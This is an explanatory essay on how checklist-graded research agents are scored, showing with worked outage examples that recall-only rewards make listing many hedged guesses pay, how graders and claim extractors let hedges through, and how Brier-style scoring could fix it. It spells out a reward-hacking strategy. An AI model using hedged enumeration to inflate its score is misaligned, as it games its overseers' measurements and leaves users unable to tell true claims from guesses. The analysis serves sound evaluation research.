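# Listing many hedged claims to score well on report checklists, and scoring rules that count wrong claims

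## How a research report is scored against a checklist

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report or a list of answers. Developers often have a second language model, the grader, score these reports against a checklist, which is a set of weighted points that a good report on the question should contain. They use the score to measure how good a finished agent is, and can also use it as the reward when training a new one.

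Suppose an engineer asks an agent why an online shop's payment service went down overnight. Three problems together caused the outage: a security certificate had expired, the service had run out of database connections, and other programs kept retrying their failed requests without limit. The checklist has one item for each. The agent's report lists ten possible causes, including an expired certificate, a full disk, a cyberattack, and a faulty recent software update. The three real causes are among the ten, so the grader ticks all three items and the report earns full marks, even though the engineer still can't tell which of the ten were real.

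Hedged enumeration here means listing many candidates, each with a hedge such as "may" or "possibly", so that some of them match the required items on the checklist.

### Reports, criteria and graders

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent as a loop. At each step the model thinks, calls a tool such as a web search, cites a source or answers, and the loop ends when it answers. The answers tend to be long. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial agents on 101 questions, and their reports averaged about 7,500 words for Google's Gemini, 6,300 for OpenAI's agent and 1,800 for Perplexity's. The questions covered topics such as business planning, historical analysis and consumer research, where many different reports could be good.

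A checklist, which most papers call a "rubric", divides the judgement of a research report into small criteria. For *ResearchRubrics*, human experts wrote 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each question, and gave each one a weight. The highest weights go to things a report must include to avoid failing, and low weights go to details that are nice to have. Some criteria cover what the question explicitly asks for, while others cover what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment.

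The grader works from fixed instructions. Sharma and colleagues tell it to judge only what the document explicitly contains and to quote its evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ask it for a short explanation and a true-or-false mark on every criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the report must meet all of them, but when a criterion lists examples after "such as", one example is enough. A report that mentions only LED bulbs therefore meets a criterion about ways to save electricity "such as" lower thermostat settings, LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices.

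Graders score reports against a checklist fairly well when the only choices are met and not met. Sharma and colleagues compared three graders with nine human experts and found agreement of 0.72 to 0.76, on a measure from 0 to 1. When they added "partially satisfied" as a third option, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. This drop is a good argument for binary marks, though Shao and colleagues allow half marks in training. Neither scale has a mark for how firmly the writer commits to a claim.

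### Why developers turned to checklists

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind that earned more. This works very well in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Answers to open questions in medicine can't be checked this way. One workaround is a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that reward models tend to pick up on surface features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons.

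They instead wrote a separate checklist for each question and rewarded the model for meeting it. Two OpenAI models drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers so that the criteria drew on some expert knowledge. At about the same time, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did something similar for ordinary user instructions. Their checklists consist of yes/no questions, and a response is acceptable only if every answer is yes.

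Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. Their best checklist method beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 percent in relative terms. In that method, the grader saw the whole checklist and gave one overall mark. Marking each item separately and adding up the marks with fixed weights did somewhat less well, and they describe it as easier to control but sometimes brittle. They also tried one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". It did worse, which they attribute to its missing what each question needs.

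The idea spread quickly, and by August 2026 *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) listed nineteen methods that use written criteria to shape training, four of them for agents.

### The coverage reward

The version that adds up ticks became the standard one. Give criterion $j$ the weight $w_j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the grader judges the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

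$$\text{coverage reward}=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The denominator is the highest total a report could get, so with positive weights the reward runs from 0 to 1. This makes scores on long and short checklists comparable.

The engineer's checklist could also weight its items and include a fourth, the length of the outage. The ten-cause report omits the length. A shorter report states it correctly and names two real causes without hedging.

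| Criterion | Weight | Ten-cause report | Shorter report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the expired certificate | 4 | met | met |
| Names the lack of database connections | 3 | met | met |
| Names the unlimited retries | 2 | met | not met |
| States how long the outage lasted | 1 | not met | met |

The ten-cause report scores (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. The shorter report scores (4 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8, although everything in it is true.

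Recall is the share of the required items that a report contains. Precision, in its simplest form, is the share of its claims that are right. Counting only the causes, the ten-cause report has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/10, while the shorter report has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/2.

The coverage reward is weighted recall. If every weight is 1, it equals the number of required items in the report divided by the total number required. The seven wrong causes don't enter the formula, so removing them or adding seventy more would leave the report's score at 0.9.

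Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, therefore call this quantity "rubric recall". They point out that it doesn't penalize redundant, unnecessary or false content unless a criterion covers it. Their definition of precision is stricter than the simple one because a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. A true remark about the year the shop opened would lower a report's precision.

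ResearchQA, a test with 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, is scored almost purely on recall. Each question has an average of about 7.5 criteria, and the score is the proportion that the answer satisfies, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other tests also count wrong answers. The grading prompt in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate faults much like the engineer's, asks for both precision and recall over the root causes in the agent's answer, along with F1, which combines the two.

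Longer reports score somewhat higher. Sharma and colleagues found correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. This may be because the score depends heavily on recall, which gives longer text more chances of matching a checklist item, or because the longer reports are better researched. Sharma and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but they say that separating the two would take an experiment that varies the length while holding the information constant.

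### Criteria for faults

All four items in the engineer's checklist are presence criteria, which a report meets by containing something. A report meets an absence criterion by avoiding an error or some unwanted content, for example "does not suggest a cyberattack". (Presence criteria carry most of the weight in the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.)

Gunjal and colleagues word each fault as something to avoid and give it a positive weight, so the formula needs no change. Other checklists name the fault, such as "suggests a cyberattack", and give it a negative weight. Marking such a criterion as met means that the report contains the fault. This is easy to get backwards, and the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues give their graders include two worked examples of it.

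Suppose the engineer's checklist gains that item with a weight of −2. Sharma and colleagues would subtract the penalty in the numerator and divide by the sum of the positive weights only, as would Shao and colleagues. The ten-cause report drops to (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7, and the shorter report stays at 0.8. Scores can fall below zero under this kind of rule. HealthBench has negative criteria for harmful responses, and one of the open search agents that Shao and colleagues tested on it scored −13, where 100 is perfect.

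Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding the fault, and they divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The ten-cause report then scores 9/12 = 0.75, and the shorter one scores 10/12, or about 0.83. A blank page would score 2/12 because it avoids the fault by suggesting nothing.

With either formula, a single negative item is enough to put the shorter report ahead. But that item penalizes only one of the seven wrong causes, the one that whoever wrote the checklist thought to forbid.

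### From a score to a training signal

To train on these scores, developers commonly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and the grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four reports score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the best report gets about +1.1 and the worst about −1.5. Training then makes the reports above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The basic method assigns a report's result to every word in it, so if the ten-cause report scores highest, training reinforces its seven wrong causes as well as its three right ones.

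Shao and colleagues trained a research agent with a variant of this method on about 9,000 questions, using checklists that a language model kept revising as the agent changed. The agent's average score on four tests of long-form research rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during the reinforcement learning stage. All four tests also grade by checklist, so the improvement was measured with the same kind of scoring used in training.

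Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's reward but moves the model further from what its designers wanted the reward to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected it in their first experiments, where models optimised for checklist completion sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without excessive or off-topic information. The criterion's wording covers padding, but not claims that are on topic and false, such as the seven wrong causes.

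## Why each extra candidate raises a recall-only score

When an agent writes a possible cause into its report, it usually can't be sure that the cause is on the checklist. Suppose the cause has probability $p$ of matching a criterion of weight $w$ that nothing else in the report meets, and let $W$ be the total weight of the checklist. Without the extra cause, that criterion earns nothing. With it, the criterion earns $w/W$ with probability $p$, so the expected score changes by

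$$\Delta = \frac{p\,w}{W}$$

Adding a candidate never lowers the expected score, because nothing in the coverage formula gets smaller as the report gets longer. A candidate with a 1 percent chance of matching adds, in expectation, a hundredth of the criterion's share, and one with no chance of matching adds zero. The report with the highest expected score therefore lists everything that has any chance of matching. The agent doesn't need good estimates of the probabilities, since listing the candidate is the best policy for every $p$ above zero.

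The derivation assumes that the checklist has only presence criteria, that the grader accepts a hedged mention, and that the report has no length limit.

### Ten candidates for three causes

Suppose an outage has three true causes, and the checklist has one equally weighted criterion for each. The agent has ten candidate causes, including the three true ones. Based on the agent's evidence, the ten candidates have probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 of being true. These sum to 3, as they must if exactly three of the ten are true.

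If the agent lists candidates from most to least probable, the expected number of true causes in the report is the sum of the listed candidates' probabilities. Dividing that sum by 3, the total number of true causes, gives expected recall. Dividing it by the number of candidates listed gives expected precision, the share of listed causes that are true.

| Candidates listed | Probability of the last one | Expected recall | Expected precision |
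|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The recall column shows the coverage reward. Listing ten candidates instead of three raises it from 0.70 to 1.00, while precision drops from 0.70 to 0.30. The three-cause report contains about one wrong cause on average, and the ten-cause report always contains seven. Adding the last two candidates still raises the expected score by a total of 0.03, even though each is wrong 19 times out of 20.

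The same reasoning applies to other things an agent can list. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) trained models to select the passages of a long document needed for an answer. It rejected plain recall as a reward because recall "would incentivize a degenerate policy of selecting all available chunks".

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, used a recall-only reward to train an agent that answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the trained agent made 18.33, about half of them repeats. Its recall was 98 percent and its precision 20 percent. In 97 percent of runs, it used up its budget without giving an answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that writes critiques. When rewarded for recall against human critiques, the model learned to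 write far too many.

### How group-relative training favours the longer list

Suppose an agent in GRPO training writes 16 reports on the outage, of which 15 list the top three candidates and one lists all ten, and two of the top three are true. The short reports score 0.67 and the long one scores 1.00. After the algorithm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, the long report has an advantage of about +3.9 and each short one has about −0.26. Training makes the long list more likely, so the next group probably contains more of them. Once half the reports in a group list all ten, the advantage is still +1 for each long report and −1 for each short one.

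The long list can't score lower than the short one, because it contains everything in the short one. The two tie only when the top three candidates are all true, which happens at most half the time because the third candidate has a probability of 0.5. A tie favours neither list, since a group whose answers all get the same score contributes no gradient (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026). So training favours the long list on at least half of such questions and never favours the short one.

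Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the gap's size on the advantage. If the long report had won by 0.01 instead of 0.33, its advantage would still be about +3.9. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that "even very small differences between responses get magnified into values of order one".

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained models to recommend films to people who had asked on Reddit, and one reward they considered was the share of repliers who had named the same film. If 40 people replied and only one list in the group contains a match, that list gets the same advantage whether one replier named the film or all 40 did. Li and colleagues call this a worst case. It is unlikely to occur in pure form with research reports, which differ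 in many ways at once, so an edge of 0.01 would usually be a small part of the spread in scores. But the other differences can raise or lower a report's score from one question to the next, while the edge from listing more candidates is always in the same direction.

### When listing stops paying

A length limit gives each candidate an opportunity cost. Suppose the report on the outage may name at most five causes. The best list is then the five most probable, with an expected recall of 2.6/3, or 0.87, and a precision of 0.52. To include a candidate with probability 0.1, the agent would have to drop one with at least 0.2, which lowers expected recall by at least 0.03. Now it pays to know which candidates are likely. (With unequal weights, the agent should rank candidates by probability times weight.)

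The agent will still fill all five places, because an empty place earns nothing, even though the fifth candidate is wrong four times out of five. On average, 2.4 of the five causes are wrong, compared with 0.9 in the three-cause report. A limit of three would do better on this question but worse on one with six true causes. Limits of this kind do work in training. Li and colleagues used a token cap and small length rewards to keep their lists near 20 films, so a model had to raise its recall mainly by choosing better films.

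Limits on words or characters are weaker, because a hedged candidate takes up so little room. HealthBench Professional, a medical test from OpenAI, charges for length instead of capping it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000), \qquad c = 2.94\times 10^{-5}$$

where $s$ is the checklist score from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters. An extra thousand characters costs about 0.03. If the outage report were scored this way, a candidate with probability 0.05 would add 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so it would be worth including at any length up to about 570 characters. "It may also have been a full disk." has 34 characters and costs 0.001. A paragraph that sets out the evidence for a full disk could easily cost more than it earns. So this price discourages long explanations much more than it discourages long lists.

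The length penalty does lower the scores of long answers. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system built from several agents, found that answers above 5,000 characters lost more to the penalty than they gained from the checklist. In *MeditronFO* (2026), further training on medical data lengthened one model's average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters and raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points. With the same length penalty, the gain was 4.6 points. Neither result separates the effect of listing claims from that of other ways of writing at length.

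Stricter grading can make a bare mention worthless. If the criterion is "shows from the logs that the certificate had expired", then "it may have been an expired certificate" earns nothing and $\Delta$ is zero. The agent has to use space for evidence, which is easier to find for true causes than for false ones. Partial credit is a weaker remedy. *Dr.Credit* (2026) grades each ResearchQA criterion at one of five levels from 0 to 1. If a bare mention gets 0.25, each candidate still adds to the score, but only a quarter as much as before.

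Some criteria require the report to commit to one answer. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a comparison of two options and a recommendation, where a good answer "makes a clear recommendation". For the outage, such a criterion might be "names the expired certificate as the main cause". Suppose this criterion has a weight of 3, which brings the total weight to 6, and the agent's best guess at the main cause is right with probability 0.6.

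- Listing all ten candidates without choosing one scores 3/6 = 0.50.
- Listing the top three and choosing a main cause has an expected score of (2.1 + 1.8)/6 = 0.65.
- Listing all ten and choosing a main cause has an expected score of (3 + 1.8)/6 = 0.80.

The criterion rewards the agent for making a choice, which is useful to the engineer, but listing the other nine candidates still raises the score. One response is to give credit for the list only when the choice is right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this for questions about long documents by giving checklist credit only when the final answer is right. When its training rewarded checklist items regardless of the answer, the average test score was 57.1 instead of 59.0, and the paper describes a bias towards "enumerating gold-like entities from the context". Under the condition, a long list can't make up for a wrong answer, but it can still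 add to the score of a right one, so a smaller incentive to list remains.

A wrong candidate lowers the score only if it triggers an absence criterion in the checklist. Some scoring rules penalize these violations heavily. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives an answer zero if it contains any safety-critical error.

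Suppose one of the candidates with probability 0.05 is a cyberattack, and the checklist gives zero to any report that wrongly suggests one. Listing the other nine candidates has an expected score of 0.98. Adding the cyberattack reduces that to 0.05, because 95 times out of 100 there was no attack and the report scores zero. Such a rule is easier to justify for a dangerous drug dose than for a mistaken guess about a full disk. Ordinary negative weights only subtract points for a wrong claim, so adding a candidate still raises the expected score if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty.

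Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. They classified 12,956 checklist criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent. Most candidates that are plausible but wrong will therefore match no criterion.

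### When a long list is the right answer

A long list isn't necessarily a bad one. If the engineer can check each candidate with a single command, all ten are welcome, and a report that left out the less likely ones would be worse. If each check means taking the shop offline for an hour, seven wrong candidates are a serious fault, even though the text of the report could be identical. Thoroughness also depends on how much of what it knows the agent shares. A list ordered from most to least likely, with rough probabilities, lets the engineer stop when the next check no longer seems worthwhile. A list in random order with "possibly" before every item doesn't allow this, but it gets the same coverage reward of 1.00.

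One could reasonably object that recall should dominate when a miss does serious harm. If one true cause stays unfixed, the payment service may fail again the next night, which is much worse than seven wasted checks. Chen and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they weighted recall more heavily than precision so that the model would gather all the evidence it needed, but they kept precision in the reward.

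Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much time a missed cause adds to the engineer's work relative to a wrong candidate. Suppose a missed cause adds 20 hours and a wrong candidate adds 1 hour. The three-cause report misses 0.9 true causes on average and includes 0.9 wrong ones, so it adds an expected 0.9 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 18.9 hours. The ten-cause report misses nothing and adds 7 hours, so the objection is right about this list. If a miss adds only 2 hours, the three-cause report adds 2.7 hours and the ten-cause report still adds 7.

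Even at 20 to 1 there is a point where the list should end. A candidate is worth including if the expected cost of leaving it out is higher than the expected cost of a wasted check:

$$p \times 20 > (1-p) \times 1$$

Adding a candidate saves time on average if its probability is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so the two candidates at 0.05 only just qualify. In another outage, adding a candidate with a 1 percent chance would save the engineer an average of 0.2 hours and waste 0.99. It would still raise the expected coverage reward, although a miss would have to waste more than 99 hours to justify adding it. Recall should weigh heavily when a miss wastes twenty times as much time as an unnecessary check, but the coverage reward doesn't count unnecessary checks at all.

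## How hedged wording gets past graders and fact-checkers

Listing extra candidates raises the score only if the grader counts a hedged mention as a match. A developer can also run a claim checker, which splits a report into short claims and looks for evidence for each one. In principle it should catch the wrong candidates that no criterion covers, but that depends on how it handles a sentence such as "The outage may have been caused by an expired certificate".

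### Three readings of one sentence

A reader could take this sentence to mean that the certificate was the cause or that it is a possible cause, or could decide that the sentence makes no checkable claim.

| Reading | Coverage grader | Claim checker |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate was the cause | no match, no charge | one false claim |
| The certificate is a possible cause | no match, no charge | one true claim |
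| No checkable claim | no match, no charge | nothing to count |

The claim about a possible cause stays true even though the certificate was fine. *Intensional Anaphora* (2026), a linguistics paper, describes an account on which "might" tests whether a statement is consistent with what is known so far. On that account, the claim is false only if the writer already had evidence against that cause, such as a log showing a valid certificate, so finding the real cause later doesn't make it false.

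Suppose a report says that a certificate may have caused an outage. If it did, the checklist has a criterion for that cause, and a grader that reads the sentence as naming the cause will mark the criterion as met. The hedge helps the score when the claim checker reads the same sentence as only raising a possibility, because a correct guess then gets full credit and a wrong one loses no points.

Suppose a report lists ten possible causes in hedged wording, three of them true, and also makes 20 plain claims, of which 18 are right. Its recall is 1.00 if the grader accepts the hedged mentions. Its precision, here the share of claims that are right, depends on how the claim checker treats the hedged ones.

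| How the checker reads the ten hedged causes | Right claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| As statements of the cause | 21 of 30 | 0.70 |
| As possible causes | 28 of 30 | 0.93 |
| As no claims | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |

A report with the same 20 plain claims that states three causes outright, two of them true, has a precision of 20/23, or 0.87, and a recall of 0.67. Under either lenient reading, the ten-cause report scores higher on both measures, so adding a precision score wouldn't fix the problem.

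Suppose a report lists eight possible causes of an outage, and one is right. The report can score well if the grader counts a hedged cause as a statement of the cause but the fact-checker doesn't. Using the same reading for both would prevent this. If a hedged cause counts as a statement of the cause, the seven wrong ones lower precision. If it counts only as a possible cause, it shouldn't meet a criterion that requires the actual cause. Wording matters for the same reason in criteria that check that a report doesn't make a certain claim. "Suggests a cyberattack" covers a hedged mention, but "states that a cyberattack caused the outage" arguably doesn't.

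### Grader errors that help a vague mention

Graders often give credit for less than a criterion requires. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader used in training marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. For each case, one language model described the structural reason for the error and another sorted the descriptions into types. (Two of the shares below come from subtracting the published figures.)

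| What the grader did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a criterion with several parts | 32.9% |
| Matched on the topic alone | 21.1% |
| Credited content that the response never stated | 17.9% |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| Accepted fewer items than the criterion required | 3.1% |

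Suppose the criterion is "states that an expired certificate caused the outage". A grader that matches only on topic might accept "certificate problems are a common source of outages". A grader that credits unstated content might infer the cause from a recommendation to monitor expiry dates. A grader that allows related concepts might accept "the certificate may have been misconfigured". These three errors make up 47 percent of the cases, and all of them let a report earn credit without stating the specific claim.

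The weaker training grader, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Graders also tend to wrongly give credit more often than they wrongly refuse it. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8 percent of criteria and wrongly refused 4.4 percent, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 5.5 percent and wrongly refused 2.4 percent.

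Mahmoud and colleagues didn't isolate hedged statements, so we don't know how many of these cases involved a hedge. The count could also miss the most relevant cases, because the three stronger models used the same grading instructions as the training grader, and those instructions have no rule about hedges. If all four models accept "may have been an expired certificate", the case isn't counted among the 53,447.

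Requiring the grader to quote its evidence is a good remedy for some of these errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims to satisfy the checklist as training went on, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. The paper's regrading method instructs the grader to quote supporting text and not to reward such claims alone. This makes it harder to credit missing content, but the grader can still quote a hedged mention as evidence.

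Automatic matching by similarity of meaning can also miss hedges. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Versions of "Alice's clearance is admin" containing "probably", "might" or "reportedly" had similarities of 0.91 to 0.92 to the original, while a paraphrase without a hedge had 0.90. A simple classifier could detect the hedges perfectly from the lists of numbers, but the similarity scores barely reflected them.

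### Graders that mark hedges down

There is also evidence that hedging can lead graders to reject correct answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had five language models grade short factual answers against a reference answer, with and without additions such as "I'm not sure, but". GPT-4o accepted 92.7 percent of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges and 73.7 percent with them. For Llama-3-8B the share fell from 95.0 to 47.8 percent, while for GPT-4-turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5 to 88.5 percent. Human graders' overall accuracy was nearly the same without hedges (87.3 percent) as with them (87.0 percent).

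The acceptance rates come from 2024 models grading single answers without a checklist, and larger models were generally less sensitive to the hedges. Still, the rates give a rough idea of how much such a penalty would matter. We can apply them to the ten candidate causes from earlier by multiplying them by the expected recall, which is 0.70 for the top three causes and 1.00 for all ten.

| Grader | Top three, stated plainly | All ten, hedged | Top three plain, other seven hedged |
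|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Llama-3-8B scores hedged claims low enough that hedging the whole list is a bad strategy. But the agent can still state its best guesses plainly and hedge the rest, which gives the highest score with both graders.

### What claim extractors do with "may"

A claim checker first extracts claims from a text, and its extraction rules largely determine how it interprets a hedge. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a checker that extracts only claims it could verify with a web search. Its instructions exclude opinions, advice and hypotheticals, giving "would be" and the subjunctive as examples of hypotheticals, but they don't mention "may" or "possibly". In one worked example, a sentence includes the claim that NBA history "might have been different" if the basketball player Kevin Garnett had played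 elsewhere. The correct output contains only the fact that Garnett made a certain remark.

Going by that example, a hedged cause might well count as no claim. But the checker extracted other tentative statements, including one that the movement of the stars "could be compared" with the flow in water clocks. The human annotators disagreed about such words too. One claim was that parents "can" choose a child's eye colour, but the source used "could". Two annotators called the claim supported, and one called the evidence inconclusive because "could" is weaker.

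More recent methods tend to preserve the hedge. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires every extracted claim to be true if the source text is true. Extracting "The certificate caused the outage" from "The certificate may have caused the outage" fails this test, because the hedged sentence could be true even if the certificate didn't cause the outage. The paper's extractor also discards sentences whose meaning it can't settle, but it checks for unclear references and unclear grammar, so it wouldn't discard a sentence just for containing "may".

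*TriQua* (2026) is stricter. Under its instructions, an extracted fact fails if it drops "might", "could", "probably" or "likely", because that turns a hypothetical statement into an absolute one. The outage sentence would therefore reach the checking stage with its "may" intact. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, have no special rule for hedges, but tell their extractor to stay faithful to the text and reuse its wording where possible. They also reproduce a checking prompt from an older method, FActScore, which gives the evidence and the claim, followed by "True or False?" If the claim is that a certificate *may* have caused the outage, and the evidence doesn't rule it out, "true" is a reasonable answer.

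These rules make sense for fact-checking, because a checker that changed "may have been" to "was" would count errors that careful writers hadn't made. But keeping the hedges also means that an agent can hedge ten guesses without being marked wrong for the false ones.

Hedges take many forms, so a list of forbidden words wouldn't stop them from getting past graders. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) defines a hedge as wording that expresses low commitment to a claim, and its examples include "often", "others", "approximately" and "up to". An agent that loses credit for "may" could write "outages like this often come from expired certificates" instead.

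### Scoring the hedge itself

Another approach is to check whether the writer had a reason to hedge. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,000 questions that each name the points an answer must cover. A question about *The Godfather*, for example, asks for its director, producer, running time and several other facts. A language model labels the answer to each point as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

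This test calculates factual accuracy by dividing the number of correct points by the total number of correct and incorrect points, leaving out uncertain ones. If a model gets four points right and three wrong, its accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57. If it hedges those three instead, its accuracy is 4/4. On its own, this measure would reward hedging everything doubtful, so Yang and colleagues add others. They ask the model a short question about each point five times and count the point as unknown if it never answers correctly. They then measure the share of hedged points that were unknown and the share of known points that the model stated correctly, both of which fall when the model hedges a known point.

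The ten models tested, from 2023 and 2024, hedged badly. In long answers, none expressed uncertainty about more than 6 percent of the points it didn't know. Only 13.8 percent of GPT-4's hedges were on points it didn't know. Such hedges would give a reader very little information about where the answer is weak.

*UNCLE* leaves hedged points out of its accuracy score, so a hedged guess can't earn credit when right while avoiding a penalty when wrong. But each question has one expected answer per point, so the test doesn't cover an agent that offers ten possible answers for the same point. No study appears to have isolated the effect of hedged lists under checklist grading. A simple, direct test would be to grade the same ten causes twice, once stated plainly and once hedged, and compare how many criteria each version meets.

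### When hedging is legitimate

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question, and a list of possibilities is the most accurate answer. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The cause could be appendicitis or a kidney stone, and a doctor might order a blood count and a urine test to find out which. Before those tests, a report that named only appendicitis would overstate the evidence.

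A writer can also have good reason to hedge when sources disagree. Marinescu and colleagues work through a claim that one source supports with probability 0.8 and another contradicts with probability 0.9. Their method combines these into a probability of 0.32 for the claim, which rises to 0.59 when they add a third source that contradicts the second. A writer reporting this dispute could say exactly which sources conflict.

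A writer who hedges legitimately usually ranks the candidates, gives rough probabilities, presents the evidence for and against each one, and either commits to a best answer or explains why the evidence is too evenly balanced to pick one. A writer using hedged enumeration can leave all of this out.

Puri and colleagues trained models to list several possible answers with a probability for each, which is close to the legitimate form of hedging. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30 for a patient who is coughing up blood. Bronchitis ranks below pneumonia in the model's reasoning, based on the patient's fever and low body weight, yet the two have equal probabilities in the list. Even a well-formed list therefore needs some checking.

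Training a model to list several answers can also make its top answer less accurate. Puri and colleagues trained models to list three diagnoses and rewarded them for the number that were correct. The lists averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three answers sampled from a model trained to give one. But the accuracy of the top answer was lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.50. The same comparison on programming problems showed gains on both measures, so the loss isn't inevitable, but it is a reason to grade the top answer separately from the list.

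An agent can fake any of these signs if graders give credit whenever the sign is present. For example, it could put its ten causes in an arbitrary order and write "30 percent" next to each. Evidence is harder to fake if the grader checks it. Probabilities are easy to invent, but a scoring rule can penalize invented ones.

### Charging for stated probabilities

The Brier rule scores a probability by its squared distance from the outcome. If a report gives a cause the probability $q$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the cause is true and $q^2$ when it is false. Suppose that leaving a cause out counts as giving it a probability of zero. The omission then costs 1 if the cause is true and nothing if it is false, so for a cause with true probability $p$ the expected cost is $p$. The expected gain from listing the cause at $q$ instead is

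$$G = p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The expected gain is largest, at $p^2$, when the stated probability $q$ equals the true probability $p$. Listing a cause honestly therefore gains 0.81 on average at $p = 0.9$, but only 0.0025 at $p = 0.05$. If the agent inflates the 0.05 to 0.5, its expected gain is −0.20. Stating any probability more than twice the true one does worse on average than leaving the cause out.

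For the ten candidate causes, with true probabilities from 0.9 down to 0.05, the expected total gains over a blank report are as follows.

| What the report lists | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| All ten, with honest probabilities | 1.72 |
| Top three, with honest probabilities | 1.55 |
| Top three, each stated as certain | 1.20 |
| All ten, each at 0.3 | 0.90 |
| All ten, each at 0.5 | 0.50 |
| All ten, each stated as certain | −4.00 |

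Adding the seven less likely causes to the top three raises this score by about 11 percent, compared with 43 percent under the coverage reward. Writing "possibly" before every cause scores far lower than giving three honest estimates, if the scorer counts "possibly" as 0.5. The rule still leaves some incentive to list more causes, since $p^2$ is always above zero. Subtracting a small amount for each listed cause would remove that incentive. If the deduction is 0.02, listing a cause is worthwhile only if $p^2$ is above 0.02, which means a probability above about 0.14, so the last five candidates drop out.

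These figures are a derivation, and nobody appears to have tested this version of the rule on research reports. It would need several things in order to work:

- The scorer must know whether each listed cause is true. If the checklist omits a real cause, an agent that finds it pays a penalty for being right.
- Every candidate needs a number, or the scorer needs a fixed table that converts words such as "possibly" and "probably" into numbers.
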